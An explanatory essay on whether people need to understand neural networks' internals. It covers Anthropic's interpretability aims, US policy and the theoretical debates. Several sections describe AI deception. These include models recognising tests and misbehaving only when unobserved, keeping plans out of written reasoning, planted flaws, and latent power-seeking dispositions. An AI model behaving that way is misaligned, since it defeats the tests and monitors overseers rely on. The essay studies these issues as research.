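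A scan needs confirmed cases to check it against. Doctors could compare early scans with what surgeons and pathologists found. AI researchers have few confirmed cases of hidden deception, so they create artificial ones. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. That is encouraging, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

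### The aim for 2027

In the essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own prediction was less optimistic, as he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

Amodei was in a hurry because he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and he called it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how they work. He therefore described interpretability as in a race with the intelligence of models, and in 2025 it was well behind. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model but suspected that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean it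 had found about 3 per cent at best. Amodei added that the race isn't all or nothing, since every advance makes it easier to diagnose some problems.

The 2027 aim is hard to score because nobody knows how many problems a model has, or therefore when a tool has found most of them. Anthropic could have set a target for the share of planted flaws that its tools detect, but as of October 2026 its public Frontier Safety Roadmap mentions neither such a target nor the 2027 aim.

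In the May 2026 version of the roadmap, Anthropic also committed to the more modest goal of using interpretability findings in its alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as the company intends, and checking its methods on intentionally misaligned models by 1 October. On 19 October, Anthropic wrote that interpretability had become an important part of these assessments and that all its recent system cards included evidence from it. But it had used misaligned models to challenge its own arguments less extensively than planned, and it retired the goal in its current form while it considered which goals are most effective for alignment.

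The system cards give a better idea of what interpretability can do now. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes experiments on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers suppressed the internal representations connected with that recognition and repeated their tests. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while other results changed little. The experiment doesn't show why. The model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests, or it may recognise misuse partly by checking whether the request is a test, so that suppressing this recognition makes it worse at spotting misuse anywhere.

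This matters more as models detect tests more often. Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models had. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and that some of its verdicts on Opus 4.8 are more confident than its methods justify.

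Anthropic now uses interpretability routinely, which was less clearly true when Amodei wrote. But finding useful evidence about particular behaviours is still far from reliably detecting most problems. The aim hasn't failed, because its target date of 2027 hasn't arrived, but Anthropic's roadmap gives no sign that success is close.

### What the US government has adopted

The US government has taken up the argument about high-stakes use. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, three months after Amodei's essay, says that technologists often can't explain why a model produced a specific output. This makes AI systems hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The passage doesn't mention deception or sentience. The White House mainly wanted the country to use AI more fully in national security, and saw poor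 understanding as an obstacle.

The Trump administration's AI plan recommended a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), priority for interpretability in the next national research plan, and a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that these were only proposals. It also lists federal interpretability research among the ideas that prominent respondents to a public consultation had proposed. The administration's plan shows that the argument persuaded officials, but it is not independent evidence that the argument is right.

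DARPA announced the AI Forge programme in June 2026 with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards. In its guide for university researchers, *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA complains that many interpretability methods reveal only correlations. It wants operators to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress, so they can audit a system or correct it when it goes wrong. The guide mentions scientific discovery as a secondary use.

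The same guide suggests that examining internals may not be the only way to explain failures. One of its five interpretability challenges is to trace, without any access to internals, the causes of failures that emerge over many steps. DARPA also warns that automated explanations may be fluent but false and so may lead people to trust a system too much.

The budgets are modest so far. DARPA's request for information described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page from the company that runs the programme's website, gives a budget cap of $1.5 million for the first round. In August 2026 the page listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists two interpretability challenges for the second round: predicting failures early enough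 to act and establishing what caused them.

None of this requires developers to explain their models. The Federation of American Scientists has argued that the government should favour interpretable AI when buying systems, especially for high-stakes uses. That would give developers a commercial reason to make their models easier to explain, but the White House's recommendations on interpretability cover only research and testing. Amodei didn't want compulsory scans because he thought the methods were so immature that it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model.

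### From useful to necessary

Most of Amodei's arguments support the claim that understanding models' internals is useful for safety. He writes that many risks would be "much easier to address" if people could interpret models, but he doesn't consider interpretability the only way to reduce them. Elsewhere he goes further and says that people "will have to see inside" models much more clearly to deal with the risk of misalignment.

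The stronger claim is harder to defend, because any alternative that works refutes it, even a combination of methods that each fall short.

Whether knowledge of a model's internals is necessary depends on the standard that people set and on the other methods they have at the time. Suppose a model has 100 hidden faults. Behavioural tests find 80 of them, and tools for studying internals find 50, including 10 that the tests missed. The tools are useful because they raise the total to 90. If a developer has to find at least 85 faults before releasing the model, the tools are also necessary, unless another method finds at least 5 of the faults the tests missed. If reading the model's written reasoning turns out to expose the same 10 faults, the developer no longer needs the tools, even though they work as well as before.

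In a passage of its roadmap dated February 2026, Anthropic states that its assessment methods and monitoring are enough to make the case that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models is "very low (though not negligible)". Those methods include some interpretability, but nothing like the reliable scan Amodei hopes for. Unless Anthropic is overconfident, developers can do without such a scan for models at that level of capability.

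The claim that explanation is necessary is most plausible for deception, because several alternatives might fail there for the same reason. If a model can tell when someone is testing it and misbehaves only at other times, more tests of the same kind won't expose it. But to escape every alternative, the model would have to recognise tests reliably, keep its plans out of its written reasoning, and get past any restrictions on it in use. DARPA's guide proposes research on sandboxes, which restrict what an AI agent can do on the assumption that it may not be trustworthy. A sandbox can work even if nobody knows what the agent is trying to achieve.

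### Ségerie's critique and the replies

Ségerie had attacked the practical case two years before Amodei's essay. He thought that other methods could probably achieve almost anything people wanted from interpretability, and do it better. He expected that if DeepMind ever announced it had discovered deception in a model, it would have done so mainly through ordinary prompting. He also admitted deliberately overstating some of his claims to start a discussion.

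Ségerie was most confident in rejecting "enumerative safety", the idea that researchers could list all of a model's features and check them for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that helps people spot guns. He compared features to atoms, which reveal little about whether the substance they make up is dangerous. He worried about properties of the whole system's behaviour, such as the ability to hack.

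This is a good objection to certifying a model by going through a list, but researchers can use a model's internals without such a list. In the Opus 4.6 experiment, they targeted representations of a single topic and observed how the model's behaviour changed. The experiment also weakens Ségerie's complaint that interpretability had taught people nothing about deception. That complaint may have been fair in 2023, but researchers can now investigate whether a model's good behaviour depends on its recognising a test, and it is hard to see how they could do so by prompting alone.

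Ségerie also quoted an argument by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger that is harder to answer. A model may be disposed to seize power if it ever gets the chance without having thought about doing so, just as a factory robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Researchers who look for deceptive thoughts would then find none. The disposition must still be present in the weights, but finding one that has never shown up in the activations is much harder than detecting a thought as it occurs.

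Ségerie wanted developers to build models that reason step by step in plain English, so that people could read their plans instead of inspecting their internals. He thought the first systems of roughly human ability would probably work this way. The critic of the Opus 4.8 card objects that people who monitor written reasoning miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Defenders of interpretability can therefore say that each method has gaps that another may fill, which is also why Amodei wants an independent check. This is a strong reply to the suggestion that interpretability research is pointless, but it doesn't show that it is necessary.

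Some of Ségerie's objections would stand even if interpretability worked. He argued that people understand atomic bombs thoroughly and are still in danger from them. Partial understanding could give developers a false sense of control, and the same insights could help them build more capable models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from the research in industries that value explanations. Ségerie also reported that 14 of the 16 projects at the end of one 2023 training programme in AI safety were on interpretability, and he thought many of the people working on them could do more good elsewhere. He didn't want the research to stop, and conceded that it could help people find strange failures.

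Ségerie's preferred alternative was to avoid building powerful and dangerous AI, at least for a few decades. If society could do that, nobody would need to scan such systems for deception. Amodei rules this out at the start of his essay, where he calls AI progress "inexorable" and says that people can steer it but not stop it. Much of the urgency of his case depends on that premise, which is convenient for the head of a company that builds such systems. Even he thought that democracies with a lead of a year or two might use part of it to let interpretability catch up. By October 2026 Anthropic was preparing proposals for how policymakers could target the pace of AI development directly.

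## The case that knowing the design and the training is enough

The scientific and practical cases both assume that people do not yet understand trained networks. Some scientists deny this, and others think we should try to understand how networks learn rather than the finished weights. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) argues that experts already understand networks because people designed and built them. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) concedes that nobody understands how a trained network works, but argues that, for now, it is better to try to understand its training procedure. Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory of training, which so far exists only in pieces. These positions are easy to confuse, but an objection to one often does not refute the others.

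### People built the networks

"Mysterianism" is the idea that people cannot understand the human mind. Guest and colleagues think it is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to take the same attitude to a machine whose mechanism is known. They argue that people know the structure of a neural network because people designed it, and that people also know what the network is for and which outputs it should give for which inputs.

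Proponents add that experts can understand a system and still be surprised by it. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings so erratically that nobody can predict its position for long, but physicists know its equations and don't call it a black box. Databases also behave in ways that experts cannot always predict or control, so if every surprise showed a lack of understanding, people would understand hardly any complicated machines.

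This is a good reply to anyone who argues from surprise alone, but the case for studying internals doesn't depend on surprise. Anyone who has the weights can predict an output by running the network, but people still don't know the algorithm it uses. Guest and colleagues' list covers the task and the machinery but omits the algorithm, which Marr placed between them.

If you wanted to beat a chess program that somebody wrote by hand, knowing its algorithm would help you a great deal. Knowing that its task is to win at chess, or examining every transistor in the computer it runs on, would not help much. If you learned that the program looks only three moves ahead, you could set a trap that closes on the fourth. If you learned instead that it only looks up positions in a stored list, you could play strange moves until it reached a position that was not on the list.

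The programmer of a chess program could tell you how far it looks ahead, because they typed in the number. Developers who train a network to play chess don't choose such a number. They show the network positions and good moves, and it might learn to look ahead, to memorise, or to do something nobody has thought of. Researchers have no idea how to choose good values for a language model's weights in advance, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025).

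The two sides therefore mean different things by "design". When Guest and colleagues say that people designed neural networks, they are right about the architecture and the training code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who say that people did not design them, are right about the algorithm. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges accepts that people understand the mathematics for making networks, since otherwise nobody could make them, but thinks that in arguably most of the ways that matter, people don't understand how networks do what they do.

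### From one unit to many

Guest and colleagues support their view by comparing networks with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability that something is true. A doctor might use it to estimate a patient's chance of having a disease from two measurements, x1 and x2. The formula multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

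p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w1x1 + w2x2 + b))

Statisticians understand this formula thoroughly, and a single unit in a neural network does much the same arithmetic. Guest and colleagues suggest that understanding one such unit gives people a mechanistic understanding of hundreds or thousands of them. They call networks "turbo-charged statistical models" that can provide only correlations.

The exclusive-or task, which asks whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, shows what difference more units make. Let the formula answer "yes" when p is above 0.5, which happens when w1x1 + w2x2 + b is above zero. To compute exclusive-or, its weights would have to meet four conditions:

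- (0, 0) must give "no", so b ≤ 0.
- (1, 0) must give "yes", so w1 + b > 0.
- (0, 1) must give "yes", so w2 + b > 0.
- (1, 1) must give "no", so w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, and adding the two "no" conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so a single logistic regression cannot compute exclusive-or, whatever its weights. Networks A and B, described earlier, compute it with three units.

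Those two networks also show that you can understand every unit without knowing what the group does. All the units in A and B follow the same rule, but A counts its inputs and B compares them. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any reasonably well-behaved function as closely as you like, so knowing how a single unit works rules out very little about what a large network might be doing.

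Physics offers a precedent. Physicists who knew how two particles collide still did not know everything about a gas, and they learned much more by working out how huge numbers of particles behave together.

The mathematical proof concerns what networks could do with the right weights, and training may never find those weights. Guest and colleagues could still be right that the networks people train do little more than correlate, but someone would have to study trained networks to find that out. "Correlation" is also too broad a word to explain much about how a network computes. One could say that the small transformer trained on modular addition had learned correlations between pairs of numbers and their sums, but that description would leave out its use of a Fourier transform.

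### The comparison with a database

Guest and colleagues concede that people fail to understand one thing about a network, the data it stores in compressed form. They compare the network to a database, which stores information about the world without understanding it. When an archive scans its papers and makes them searchable, historians care about the documents' contents, not the search software. Similarly, someone puzzled by a language model's answer may really be puzzled by the vast amount of text the model was trained on.

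The comparison to a database is useful because many of a model's habits come from its training text. But a database keeps its records separate from its search procedure, which programmers wrote and which works the same way whatever the records contain. In a trained network, the same weights hold the information and determine how the network uses it, and training sets them all.

A network also needs a method for compressing its training data. A chess network might judge positions by adding up the pieces, with three points for a knight and five for a rook. This compresses the training games drastically because it ignores where the pieces stand. Another network might learn from the same games to look two moves ahead. The two networks would make different mistakes, and someone who had read every training game still wouldn't know which network made which mistakes.

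Experiments provide evidence that a network's method can change while its training data stay the same. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts answering unseen examples correctly. Measures of the network's internal complexity, such as the length of its shortest description, typically fall at the same time. The network appears to replace its memorised examples with a more compact and general method.

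According to the paper, this shift is hard for people with a deflationary view of language models to explain. Someone who thinks of networks as databases could reply that the network has merely found a better way to compress its data, which may be true. But a way of compressing data is an algorithm, so people who don't know how a network compresses its data don't fully understand the network, even if it is a database.

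### Why people call networks mysterious

Many experts say they don't understand neural networks, which is odd if they do. Guest and colleagues therefore offer an "error theory", an account of why people hold a mistaken belief. They argue that "understanding" is not a technical term in these discussions, and that people have co-opted the word for a story that sells artificial intelligence by making it seem mysterious.

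AI companies have a motive to make their products sound impressive, but that doesn't make what they say false. Mystery can also hurt sales, because it makes AI harder to use in fields such as mortgage lending and defence. A sales motive also doesn't explain every claim that networks are poorly understood. Lillicrap and Kording, writing to advise neuroscientists and not to attract customers, said that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how processing in trained networks truly works.

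The complaint about the word "understand" is partly fair, because people often say that "nobody understands AI" without explaining what they mean. But some researchers do define it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by its practical uses, and although one can disagree with their definition, it is clear enough to show that people don't yet understand large networks very well. Guest and colleagues need a definition too, since they say that experts "grasp" the computational properties of these systems.

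They also claim, more radically, that laws connecting Marr's levels are impossible in principle, in both machines and brains. If they mean general laws for deducing the algorithm from the task, they have a point, since several algorithms can perform the same task. But people can still connect the levels in a particular case without such laws. For example, anyone can work out from network A's nine weights that it counts its inputs.

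Guest and colleagues make a stronger argument when they warn against concluding that a network thinks like a person merely because its algorithm is unknown. They accuse scientists who replace human participants with neural networks in their studies of abandoning their scientific duty. That criticism can be right even if networks contain algorithms that nobody has yet identified. An unidentified algorithm gives scientists one more reason not to assume that a network can stand in for a person.

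### Lillicrap and Kording on what can be written down briefly

Lillicrap and Kording start by accepting that researchers do not understand how trained networks compute, which Guest and colleagues deny. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and students can learn to understand those lines. After training, the network has millions of weights, and although researchers can inspect every one, they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

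Lillicrap and Kording think the difference is that the code is short. People understand a system when they have a compact description they can use, for example to invent variants for new tasks. They allow that someone may one day find a way to reason about systems that have no compact description, but they don't think anyone has so far.

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate this with board games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules can never lose. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for Go. If a game of Go lasts 800 moves and each move offers 100 possibilities, there are 100^800, or 10^1600, games. Learning something that rules out half of them leaves about 10^1599.7, which is hardly any progress. They think perfect play at Go needs so many rules that nobody can know the number. A player who learned any small set of them could still learn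 a lot from the rest about how to play better. They add that people have long tried to distil Go into instructional books, largely without success.

A large number of possible games doesn't prove that a game has no short solution. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With big enough piles, Nim has as many possible games as you like, yet its winning method is short. The player writes the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and whenever possible leaves an even number of ones in each column. Somebody who hadn't discovered this method might think that Nim had no short solution. The argument about Go therefore depends on people's failure to find short rules, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

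Lillicrap and Kording also cite attempts to shrink trained networks, for example by distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one. Researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Lillicrap and Kording stress that people can't understand even the compressed versions. They add that nobody could readily turn the simpler networks that recognise handwritten digits into a form people can read.

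They trace the difficulty to the world these networks learn about. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so anyone who knows them must have stored them. People recognise perhaps 30,000 categories of objects and know a lot about each. A system that does the same must contain a large amount of information that cannot be compressed.

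Nobody will ever summarise a large network's knowledge on a page, but its algorithm might still be short. A spelling checker may contain 100,000 words, but its method fits in a sentence: look up each word, and if it isn't on the list, suggest the listed words that differ from it by one letter. One can understand how the checker works without knowing all its words. Lillicrap and Kording's figure of 100,000 numbers is what it takes to build a working copy of the network, which is more than an explanation has to provide. The spelling checker is an easy case, however, because its programmer kept the list and the method apart. Researchers would need evidence beyond this figure to tell whether they can separate the two in a trained network.

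Lillicrap and Kording write that it may eventually be possible to understand a network trained on ImageNet, and they suggest that researchers try, because such a network is far easier to study than a brain. They also say that someone might prove the task impossible, or that it might take an AI more intelligent than people.

Lillicrap and Kording set a demanding standard. They say a useful description of trained networks would let people write code that builds a powerful network without any training. The researcher who set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand met this standard for one circuit in an image classifier. That falls far short of building the whole classifier by hand, but it is the kind of progress they said would count.

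Their advice was meant for neuroscience: if brains, like networks, store what they have learned in a huge number of connections, scientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) draws a different lesson from this resemblance. It questions why people who assume that artificial networks can't be understood should think the brain is any different. It proposes testing neuroscientists' methods on artificial networks, and warns against using only simple test cases, which favour methods that find the mechanisms researchers already expect.

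### What the training recipe leaves out

Much of Lillicrap and Kording's case rests on usefulness. Papers about successful networks describe the architecture, the objective, the learning rule and the source of the data, which lets other researchers build similar or better networks. The finished weights are of little use for anything except the task the network already performs. Someone who had the weights but no idea how learning worked couldn't adapt the network to a new task.

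The argument that knowing the design and the training is enough is strong for anyone who wants to build the next network, but weaker for someone who has to deal with the present one, such as an engineer who wants to know why it fails on certain photographs. The engineer can retrain the network on more examples without knowing the cause, and this may often be sensible. But the engineer can't predict from the design and the training which other photographs will cause the same failure.

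Knowing the design and training sometimes helps explain a particular network's behavior. CLIP misclassified an apple because of the label stuck on it. Someone who knew that CLIP was trained to match pictures with text could guess that it would learn to recognize written words, since the text that accompanies a picture often repeats words that appear in it. This makes the mistake less surprising, but it doesn't show how CLIP combines the words in a picture with the rest of the image, or how large a label must be to cause a misclassification.

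The same recipe can also lead to different algorithms. Networks A and B have the same architecture and task, but one counts and the other compares, and no one could tell which is which from the architecture and task alone. A defender of the recipe could correctly reply that it determines the result once it includes the random starting weights and the order of the examples. But for most networks, the only way to find out the result is to run the training, which produces a set of weights without explaining how they work.

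Lillicrap and Kording also assume that people who understand the training code understand the training. This is true of the toy network with a single weight but not of large networks, whose training must itself be explained before it can explain the trained network. Simon and colleagues write that developers still train networks by methods they found largely through trial and error, and that understanding of deep learning "remains primitive". Networks generalise to new examples better than older theories of learning can explain.

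### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues agree with Guest and colleagues that nothing about the learning process is hidden. Researchers know the equations and can record every weight at every step. The difficulty is that so many weights affect one another at once. Simon and colleagues think that this complexity conceals regularities, and that a theory of them is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. They give five lines of evidence:

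- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. If every unit passes on its weighted sum without any further rule, and certain other assumptions hold, the equations show that training picks up the strongest patterns linking inputs to outputs first and the weaker ones later. More realistic networks also often learn simpler functions before complex ones.
- Networks become easier to describe if theorists imagine them as infinitely large. Theorists can then treat the units in a layer as a population, without following each one. This revealed that, depending on the scale of the starting weights, training either hardly changes a network's internal representations or reshapes them thoroughly.
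- Some broad quantities obey simple laws. A network's error on new data falls along a predictable curve as developers increase the computing power, the data or the number of weights, although nobody can yet reliably calculate the steepness of that curve in advance.
- Theorists can separate the effects of hyperparameters, which are the settings that developers choose for training. If a developer doubles both the step size and the number of examples in each step, and halves the number of steps, the training often follows nearly the same path.
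- Different networks often behave alike, which suggests which phenomena a general theory ought to explain.

One of the laws concerns the step size, and the one-weight network from the first section is enough to derive its main number. There the error was (2w − 6)², and its slope was 4(2w − 6), which is the same as 8(w − 3). The slope therefore rises by 8 whenever w rises by 1. This rate of change is the sharpness of the error curve. In each round, the programmer subtracts the step size times the slope from w, so the distance between w and the correct value of 3 changes as follows:

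new distance = old distance × (1 − step size × sharpness)

With a step size of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 − 0.05 × 8, or 0.6. The distance shrinks from 2 to 1.2 to 0.72, and w approaches 3. With a step size of 0.3, the multiplier is −1.4. Each step overshoots by more than the one before, and w goes from 1 to 5.8 to −0.92 to about 8.49. The boundary between convergence and divergence is a multiplier of −1, where w jumps back and forth by the same amount forever. This happens when the sharpness equals 2 divided by the step size.

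In this example the sharpness is always 8. In a real network, sharpness means the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and it changes as the weights change. Simon and colleagues show results for three architectures trained on a standard set of small photographs, using all the examples in every step. The sharpness rose during training until it reached about 2 divided by the step size, then hovered at or just above that value. With a step size of 0.02, the law predicts that the sharpness will settle near 100.

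The weights of a real network don't diverge once the sharpness exceeds this value, even though the single-weight example suggests they should, because the curvature of the error surface varies from place to place. When the weights start to swing back and forth across a steep valley, the swings push them towards flatter ground, and the sharpness falls again. Theorists understand this well enough to predict the path of the weights closely. They understand less well why the sharpness rises in the first place. They have proved that it rises in the simplified networks without a further rule, but they can't yet explain it quantitatively in realistic ones.

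Nobody could have found this law by reading the training code, so learning mechanics adds to knowledge of the design and training. But with the same step size, the sharpness settles near the same value in all three architectures, so knowing that value doesn't explain how a particular network recognises a cat.

Other results explain part of what happens inside a network. By the end of training, the activations in a classifier's last inner layer tend to form one tight cluster for each class, with the centres of the clusters equally far apart. With three classes, the centres form an equilateral triangle. Theorists can explain this arrangement as the one that best satisfies the training objective under certain conditions. This doesn't explain how the earlier layers identify a picture as a cat, only where the picture ends up in the last inner layer.

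### Physics alongside biology

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They expect each field to help the other, and they don't offer their theory as a substitute for looking inside trained networks. A theory of training might give interpretability researchers firmer foundations, for example by explaining why networks form the features they do. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a commentary on their proposal, also treats the two approaches as complementary.

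A modern network has hundreds of billions of weights, and Simon and colleagues admit that a theory that followed each of them would be almost hopeless. They point out that physicists faced the same problem with gases. The law that relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature assumes infinitely many particles, but it accurately describes real gases. Many theorists similarly believe that practical networks are rough, finite approximations to infinitely large ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. They say that finding a benefit of finite size that can't be obtained in any other way would refute it.

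Lillicrap and Kording had rejected the comparison with gases seven years earlier. They argued that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry the effects of a lifetime. They therefore doubted that a few variables could describe how a brain performs complicated tasks. Simon and colleagues can accept this objection because they mostly want to predict totals and averages, such as a network's error, and an average can obey a simple law even if every weight has its own history. But an algorithm depends on which units connect to which, and averaging would erase that information.

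Learning mechanics might eventually also explain the algorithm a network learns. Simon and colleagues want the theory to cover internal representations and final weights, and they mention solvable models of the algorithmic structure that networks learn in modular arithmetic. If theorists could derive from the data and the architecture that a network would use a Fourier transform, knowing the design and the training would be enough to explain that network. At present they can attempt this only for very small tasks. No one can derive a large language model's algorithm from its design and training, so anyone who wants to know it has to study the trained network.

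## The case for engineering, testing and higher-level study

Developers built large networks without waiting for a theory of training, and many of them think they were right to do so. They usually grant that understanding is valuable, but they dispute whether it has to come first and how much of it a particular job requires.

### The quarrel over alchemy

In December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi told the machine learning conference then called NIPS that the field had become alchemy. He was accepting an award for an influential older paper. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported that he credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists later had to dismantle their theories. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as writing that alchemy is fine for photo-sharing services,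 but he objected to it in systems that govern healthcare or influence elections.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had the theory. His examples were steam engines and aeroplanes, which Simon and colleagues also used later, and the telescope, which came before optics. He thought this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it matters in practice.

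LeCun also thought it dangerous to insist on theory. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, partly because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, even though the networks often worked. They turned to methods they could prove things about. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that alchemical approaches are important because they speed researchers up and fix immediate problems. But he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems about small building blocks, so that newcomers could learn what experts like LeCun had picked up from experience. LeCun liked the idea but doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks exist. He pointed out that physicists have no general formula for how three bodies move under one another's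 gravity.

Rahimi and LeCun were talking mainly about how to build and train networks. Hutson (2018), in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, distinguishes the alchemy problem from the difficulty of explaining how a particular AI reached its conclusions. In 2018, Rahimi and his colleagues proposed, among other remedies, deleting parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still worked. Researchers can do this without knowing what any circuit in the trained network does. LeCun's historical argument is still relevant, because if people can build networks without a theory of training, they can presumably also build them without knowing the algorithms the networks learn.

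### Steam engines as a test case

LeCun is right that the steam engine came before the theory that explained it. Thomas Newcomen had a working engine in 1712 and James Watt patented his improvement in 1769, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the founding work of thermodynamics until 1824. Waiting for the theory would have delayed both the engine and the theory, since Carnot was trying to understand engines.

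Watt improved the steam engine by working out why it wasted steam, not by blind trial and error. While repairing a model of Newcomen's engine, he noticed how much steam it used. Each stroke cooled the cylinder to condense the steam, and the next stroke wasted fresh steam heating it up again. He added a separate vessel for the condensing so that the cylinder could stay hot. He had no general theory of heat engines, which would be the counterpart of a learning mechanics for neural networks, but he knew what was happening inside this engine. That knowledge was closer to what researchers gain by finding a circuit in a network.

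Thermodynamics later told engineers something they could hardly have learned by tinkering. In its modern form, Carnot's result gives the largest fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

The temperatures are measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 kelvin), the efficiency limit is about 19 per cent, no matter how good the valves are. Steam at 200 °C raises it to about 36 per cent. Rudolf Diesel started from this theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s, so by then the theory came before the engine.

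The history of boilers supports the engineering approach to safety. Boilers exploded throughout the nineteenth century, and people made them safer largely with safety valves, pressure tests, inspections and better metal. Thermodynamics played a smaller part. The comparison is limited, however, because a neural network, unlike a boiler, may behave differently when it is being tested.

Some of LeCun's other examples depend on which theory one picks. Radio did come before information theory, as he says, but it came after James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves, which Heinrich Hertz was testing when he first produced radio waves. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. LeCun's history therefore shows that engineers need not wait for theory, but not that they usually do best without it.

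Cryptography is a less helpful precedent for him. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) likens the field before its modern theory to alchemy. For centuries people thought their ciphers were secure because they knew of nobody who had broken them, and then others broke them. An engine's owner mostly needs it to run, but a cipher has to withstand attacks its designer hasn't thought of. A network's translations can be judged as an engine is, by how well it works, but its resistance to jailbreaks is more like a cipher's security.

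### The debate of 2017

In a debate at the same conference, LeCun argued that interpretability is not necessary for machine learning, and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research argued that it is. NeurIPS's official listing, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), also names Simard but doesn't record which side he took.

A commenter on Andrew Gelman's blog (2018) summarised LeCun's main point as "testing is what matters in the end". Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone learned how it worked, around 1970. New drugs go through trials in stages, and researchers stop a trial if too many patients die. Caruana thought that people can find some faults in the testing itself only if they can interpret the results.

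One example comes from work in the 1990s on predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate model, but the researchers thought it too dangerous to use, for reasons Caruana (2017) explained in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. A separate model made of readable rules had learned from the same records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk. According to Nautilus, asthmatic patients had done well because the hospital gave them extra care. Caruana and his colleagues concluded that the network must have learned the same pattern.

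An ordinary test would miss this. Suppose that 10 per cent of pneumonia patients in the records died, but only 5 per cent of those with asthma, all of whom went to intensive care. The network predicts a 5 per cent risk of death for asthmatics. Researchers check this against records they had set aside and find it correct, because the asthmatics in those records went to intensive care too. If the hospital then sends low-risk patients home, asthmatics lose the treatment that made them low-risk. Testing the network on more records of the same kind would make everyone more confident in it without revealing the problem.

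LeCun conceded only that one has to be careful in testing. His answer is partly fair, since a trial in which doctors acted on the network's advice could have exposed the fault, though patients might have died. But the researchers learned from the readable rules what to be careful about. The example is weaker as an argument for studying a network's internals, because nobody examined them. The researchers found the problem by reading a simpler model, and a doctor who looked through the data might have found it too.

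Aspirin is also a mixed example. Doctors gave it to feverish children for decades before researchers linked it, around 1980, to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can be fatal. Long use had not revealed the danger, which counts against LeCun's argument. But scientists had known since 1971 how aspirin relieves pain, and that knowledge had not revealed the danger either. Researchers found the link by comparing children who fell ill with children who did not.

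The statistician who wrote the post on Gelman's blog sided with Caruana for his own kind of work, where collecting new data takes money or causes human suffering and he must be able to sense-check a prediction. He saw no need for interpretability in games such as Go, where a computer can generate endless data for free. This division is sensible because engineers can learn from mistakes that are frequent and do little harm.

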